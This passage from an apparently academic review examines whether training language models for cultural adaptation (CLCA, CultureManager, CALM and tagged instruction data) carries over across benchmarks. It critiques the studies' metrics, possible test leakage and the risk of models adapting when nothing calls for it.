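When Resck and colleagues trained Llama to give the same answer in every language, it became more consistent but followed personas less well. Similarly, a model trained to adapt to cultures may improve on the measure the researchers chose but stay the same, or get worse, on others. A developer who trains a model on survey answers presumably wants it to give users better advice, so it matters whether gains on one measure carry over to others.

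The usual argument for training is that a prompt can only draw out what a model has already learned. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag cultural content in 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The model tagged such content in 65% of the pretraining web text, 12% of a dataset of instructions for training assistants, and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. Most of this content was facts, or mentions of things like food and holidays. The researchers think this helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on social situations. The drop from 65% may be smaller than it looks, because the web sample gave small languages far more weight than they have on the web.

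### Simulated conversations and survey values

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, start from the idea that people acquire a culture by imitating others, receiving instruction and working out what others intend. Their method, CLCA, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 adapts existing social scenarios to a target country, so that a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. It also writes new scenarios, some of them from norms in the Cultural Atlas. Each scenario has two characters with a name, age, gender, job and private goal.
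2. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the characters. Their instructions describe the culture using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map.
3. GPT-4 rates each conversation for quality and cultural fit, and the researchers discard the ones it confidently rates as bad. This left 509 conversations, from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom.
4. A model labels the intent behind each turn and notes whether it reflects a cultural expectation.
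5. A smaller model trains on two tasks together: continuing the conversation as each character, and stating the intent behind a turn.

The researchers then took 1,000 real respondents from each of five countries (China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom) and had the trained models answer 44 questions from the World Values Survey as each of them. They counted how many individual answers matched, and compared the overall distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

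divergence = average over questions of Σ P log(P/Q)

P is the share of simulated people who choose an option, Q is the share of real people who do, and the sum runs over the options. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Training reduced the divergence for six of the seven models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B's divergence fell most, from 0.601 to 0.511. Its individual matches rose from 31.6% to 39.7%, but the average rise across the seven models was only 2.7 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, but even without training it matched 44.1% of answers, more than the trained Llama did.

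Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on other material to find out what caused the gain:

| Training material | Individual matches | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 0.601 |
| Maths problems | 32.9% | 0.590 |
| Conversations about Wikipedia pages on each culture | 32.4% | 0.601 |
| Role-play about local foods, festivals and so on | 31.5% | 0.613 |
| Intent labels only | 31.2% | 0.604 |
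| Social conversations only | 34.5% | 0.570 |
| Social conversations and intent labels | 39.7% | 0.511 |

The two sets of conversations about cultural facts made almost no difference to the survey answers. This suggests that training on knowledge doesn't carry over to values, but the experiment didn't test knowledge, so the model may not have learned the facts. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the social conversations improved anything besides survey answers.

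The training data and the test also both draw on the World Values Survey. The role-play instructions used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which condenses the survey's results, so they contained a summary of what the test measures. Some of the gain may come from passing this summary on to the smaller model.

Liu and colleagues warn that the synthetic conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures, and that GPT-4's ratings may be biased. In one of their examples, Li Wei, a guard in a Chinese shopping mall, offers to walk an older tourist to the restroom. The intent label attributes the offer to respect and courtesy, "as is customary in Chinese culture". A guard in Ohio might do the same, and a model trained on many such labels could learn to explain ordinary politeness as Chinese tradition.

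### Training for particular tasks

In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues propose CultureManager, a method that trains a model on examples of the task it will perform. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture and a task, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic, and turns the web pages that a search tool collects into labelled examples in the task's format. The researchers use about 1,000 examples per culture to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. For each new text, the model first classifies the culture it belongs to and loads the matching adapter, or answers "Others" and uses no adapter.

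They tested the method on ten classification tasks, two for each of five cultures, and on the hard version of CulturalBench for five countries. The table gives average F1 scores, calculated from the published results.

| | Ten tasks (Llama-3.1-8B) | CulturalBench (Qwen-2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40.3 | 42.2 |
| Anthropological prompting | 48.7 | 31.6 |
| Training on survey answers | 43.5 | 47.2 |
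| CultureManager | 54.9 | 60.0 |

CultureManager did best on both benchmarks, but GPT-4o wrote separate training examples in the format of each, so the results don't show a gain on one carrying over to the other. Training on survey answers tests this better because neither benchmark looks like a survey. This training raised the average on the Arabic tasks from 31 to 43 but lowered it on the Chinese tasks from 30 to 23. On CulturalBench, the score rose for four countries and fell for Spain, from 58 to 49.

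CultureManager's lead over anthropological prompting is also less impressive than the averages suggest. Across the ten tasks, it comes mostly from Chinese, where CultureManager scored 50 and the prompt scored 28. In the other four languages, CultureManager led by 1 to 4 points. The two Chinese tasks are detecting gender bias, where scores varied widely between training runs, and detecting spam, which has little to do with culture. With the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, CultureManager improved on a plain prompt only slightly in Arabic (67.6 compared with 65.1), but it still helped a great deal in Bengali.

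Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a tenth of the inputs from each task, without their labels, when it wrote the training examples. They checked that no training example was an exact copy of a test item, but a model trained on them still learns what the test looks like as well as what people in Turkey find offensive.

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds components to the model itself, in this case Qwen3-32B. The first separates a text's topic from explicit cultural concepts, such as honorifics, and from subtler signals, such as tone and indirectness. Training then moves the model's internal representations of texts from the same culture closer together and those of texts from different cultures further apart. Small specialist networks process these representations, and the system uses their output to write itself a prompt. Finally, the system infers a culture from its own answer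 and may revise the answer once if the two don't match.

CALM was more accurate than GPT-4 at predicting whether people in five English-speaking countries would call a post hateful (83.7% compared with 78.2%). It scored 85.3 at detecting stereotypes, compared with 64.8 for GPT-4o and 82.8 for BERT, a much older and smaller model trained for the task. It was also the best at telling apart the values expressed in answers by various language models, with 23.0% compared with 18.7% for the next best system. GPT-4 did better on true-or-false statements about cultures, scoring 93.1 compared with 89.1 for CALM.

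The comparison leaves out Qwen3-32B with a plain prompt, so these results don't show how much the new components add. Shen and colleagues attribute the gains to their design rather than to the size of the model. But when they built CALM on smaller Qwen models, its score on the true-or-false statements fell to 81.2 with 14 billion parameters and 76.8 with 8 billion. Each test also has its own trained classifier, so good scores on all four show that researchers can train the design for each task, but not whether improving at one task helps with another. None of the four tasks involves advising a user.

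### One model, several measures

The cleanest way to find out whether gains carry over is to train a model once and test it in several ways. Sahu and colleagues did this with two versions of a small multilingual model. In one experiment, they further trained the finished model on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset. In the other, they trained the version without instruction training on the whole dataset, with their tags attached so that the model could learn which examples concerned, say, Brazil or social norms. They compared this with training on the same data without tags.

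| Change in points | NormAd | BLEnD (everyday facts) | BBQ (social bias) | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural examples only | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| All examples, with tags | +8.0 | −1.0 | +6.0 | 0.0 |

With tags, the model got much better at judging social situations, but its knowledge of everyday facts slipped slightly. This fits the idea that applying norms and knowing facts are partly separate abilities. A test of facts alone would have missed the improvement.

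The eight-point gain may not be specifically cultural, because the tags also describe the topic, task and language of each example. The instructions for the tagging model also included sample items from NormAd and BBQ, the two tests on which scores improved, but none from BLEnD. These samples may have shaped the tags to suit those tests, though so few could hardly leak the answers. The average NormAd score also doesn't show what the model got better at. Answering "Neither" more often could be enough to raise it, given the problem with Neutral stories that Singh and colleagues describe.

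Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether training on World Values Survey answers helps models recognize what people in a culture find offensive. They trained an adapter for each of ten cultures and tested every adapter on all ten. If the training had taught Korean values, for example, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean posts. They measured this with a score called C-DIST:

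C-DIST = average over cultures of (F1 of the culture's own adapter / best F1 of any adapter on that culture's test)

With Llama-3.1-8B, C-DIST was 0.76, so adapters for other cultures often did better than a culture's own adapter. An earlier version of the model, without instruction training, improved at recognizing offensive posts, with its average F1 rising from 23.8 to 27.2. But it also gave fewer invalid answers, and the researchers attribute the gain to better instruction following.

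Adding NormAd's stories to the survey data raised C-DIST to 0.89 and F1 from 29.6 to 40.9 in the instruction-trained Llama. This is some evidence for teaching models through situations, but F1 hardly changed for Gemma and Qwen. C-DIST is also a poor measure of distinctiveness at the top of its range, because ten identical adapters would tie for best on every test and produce a perfect score of 1.

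### No recipe for the training data

In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can predict which training data will help. They collected 9 to 13 datasets each in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, measured properties such as variety of vocabulary, repetition and how similar the examples were in meaning, and condensed these measurements into three components per language. They then trained separate copies of a Llama, a Mistral and a DeepSeek model on each dataset and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

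No component predicted improvement across models, tests and languages. In Arabic, the first component correlated at 0.85 with Llama's score on one knowledge test, while Mistral's score on another correlated with the second component. Even the strong correlations deserve little trust, because with only nine Arabic datasets and more than a hundred combinations of component, model and test, some would be high by chance.

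The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, comparing models trained on examples that scored high or low on a component with models trained on random examples from the same dataset. Some choices helped fairly often. In Japanese, examples high on the first component gave better results than random ones in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse results in one. But the same choice could help one model and harm another. Examples low on the third component of CIDAR, an Arabic instruction dataset, raised DeepSeek's average result by 0.117 of the observed range of scores and lowered Llama's by 0.112.

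Masoud and colleagues tested knowledge, values and norms separately, which few others have done. But their main analysis relates each test to the data, and their second experiment pools the tests, so neither directly shows whether a model that improved on knowledge also improved on values. CIDAR supplied both training data and test questions, so a model trained on it may have had an advantage on those questions.

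### Adapting when nothing calls for it

Training a model to adapt to culture could make it adapt too often. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) gives an early warning of this. It reports that training GPT-2 on global surveys made the model better at inferring how moral norms differ between countries, but worse on a set of English norms that did not vary by country.

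The newer studies mostly check for side effects with maths or general-knowledge tests. These can reveal damage, such as the five-point drop in maths in Sahu and colleagues' model. But a model that solves equations correctly may still bring up ancestral customs when a user with a Vietnamese name asks about a rash. Detecting this requires test users whose background is visible but shouldn't change the answer, or who have rejected their culture's norms, like some of the personas in CCBENCH. None of these training studies reports such a test.

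CultureManager can leave an answer unadapted by choosing "Others". But Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model picked the right culture using only texts from the five cultures, so they didn't test whether it would choose "Others" when it should. The model is instructed to judge by language as well as content, so a British user who writes in Spanish might get the Spanish adapter.
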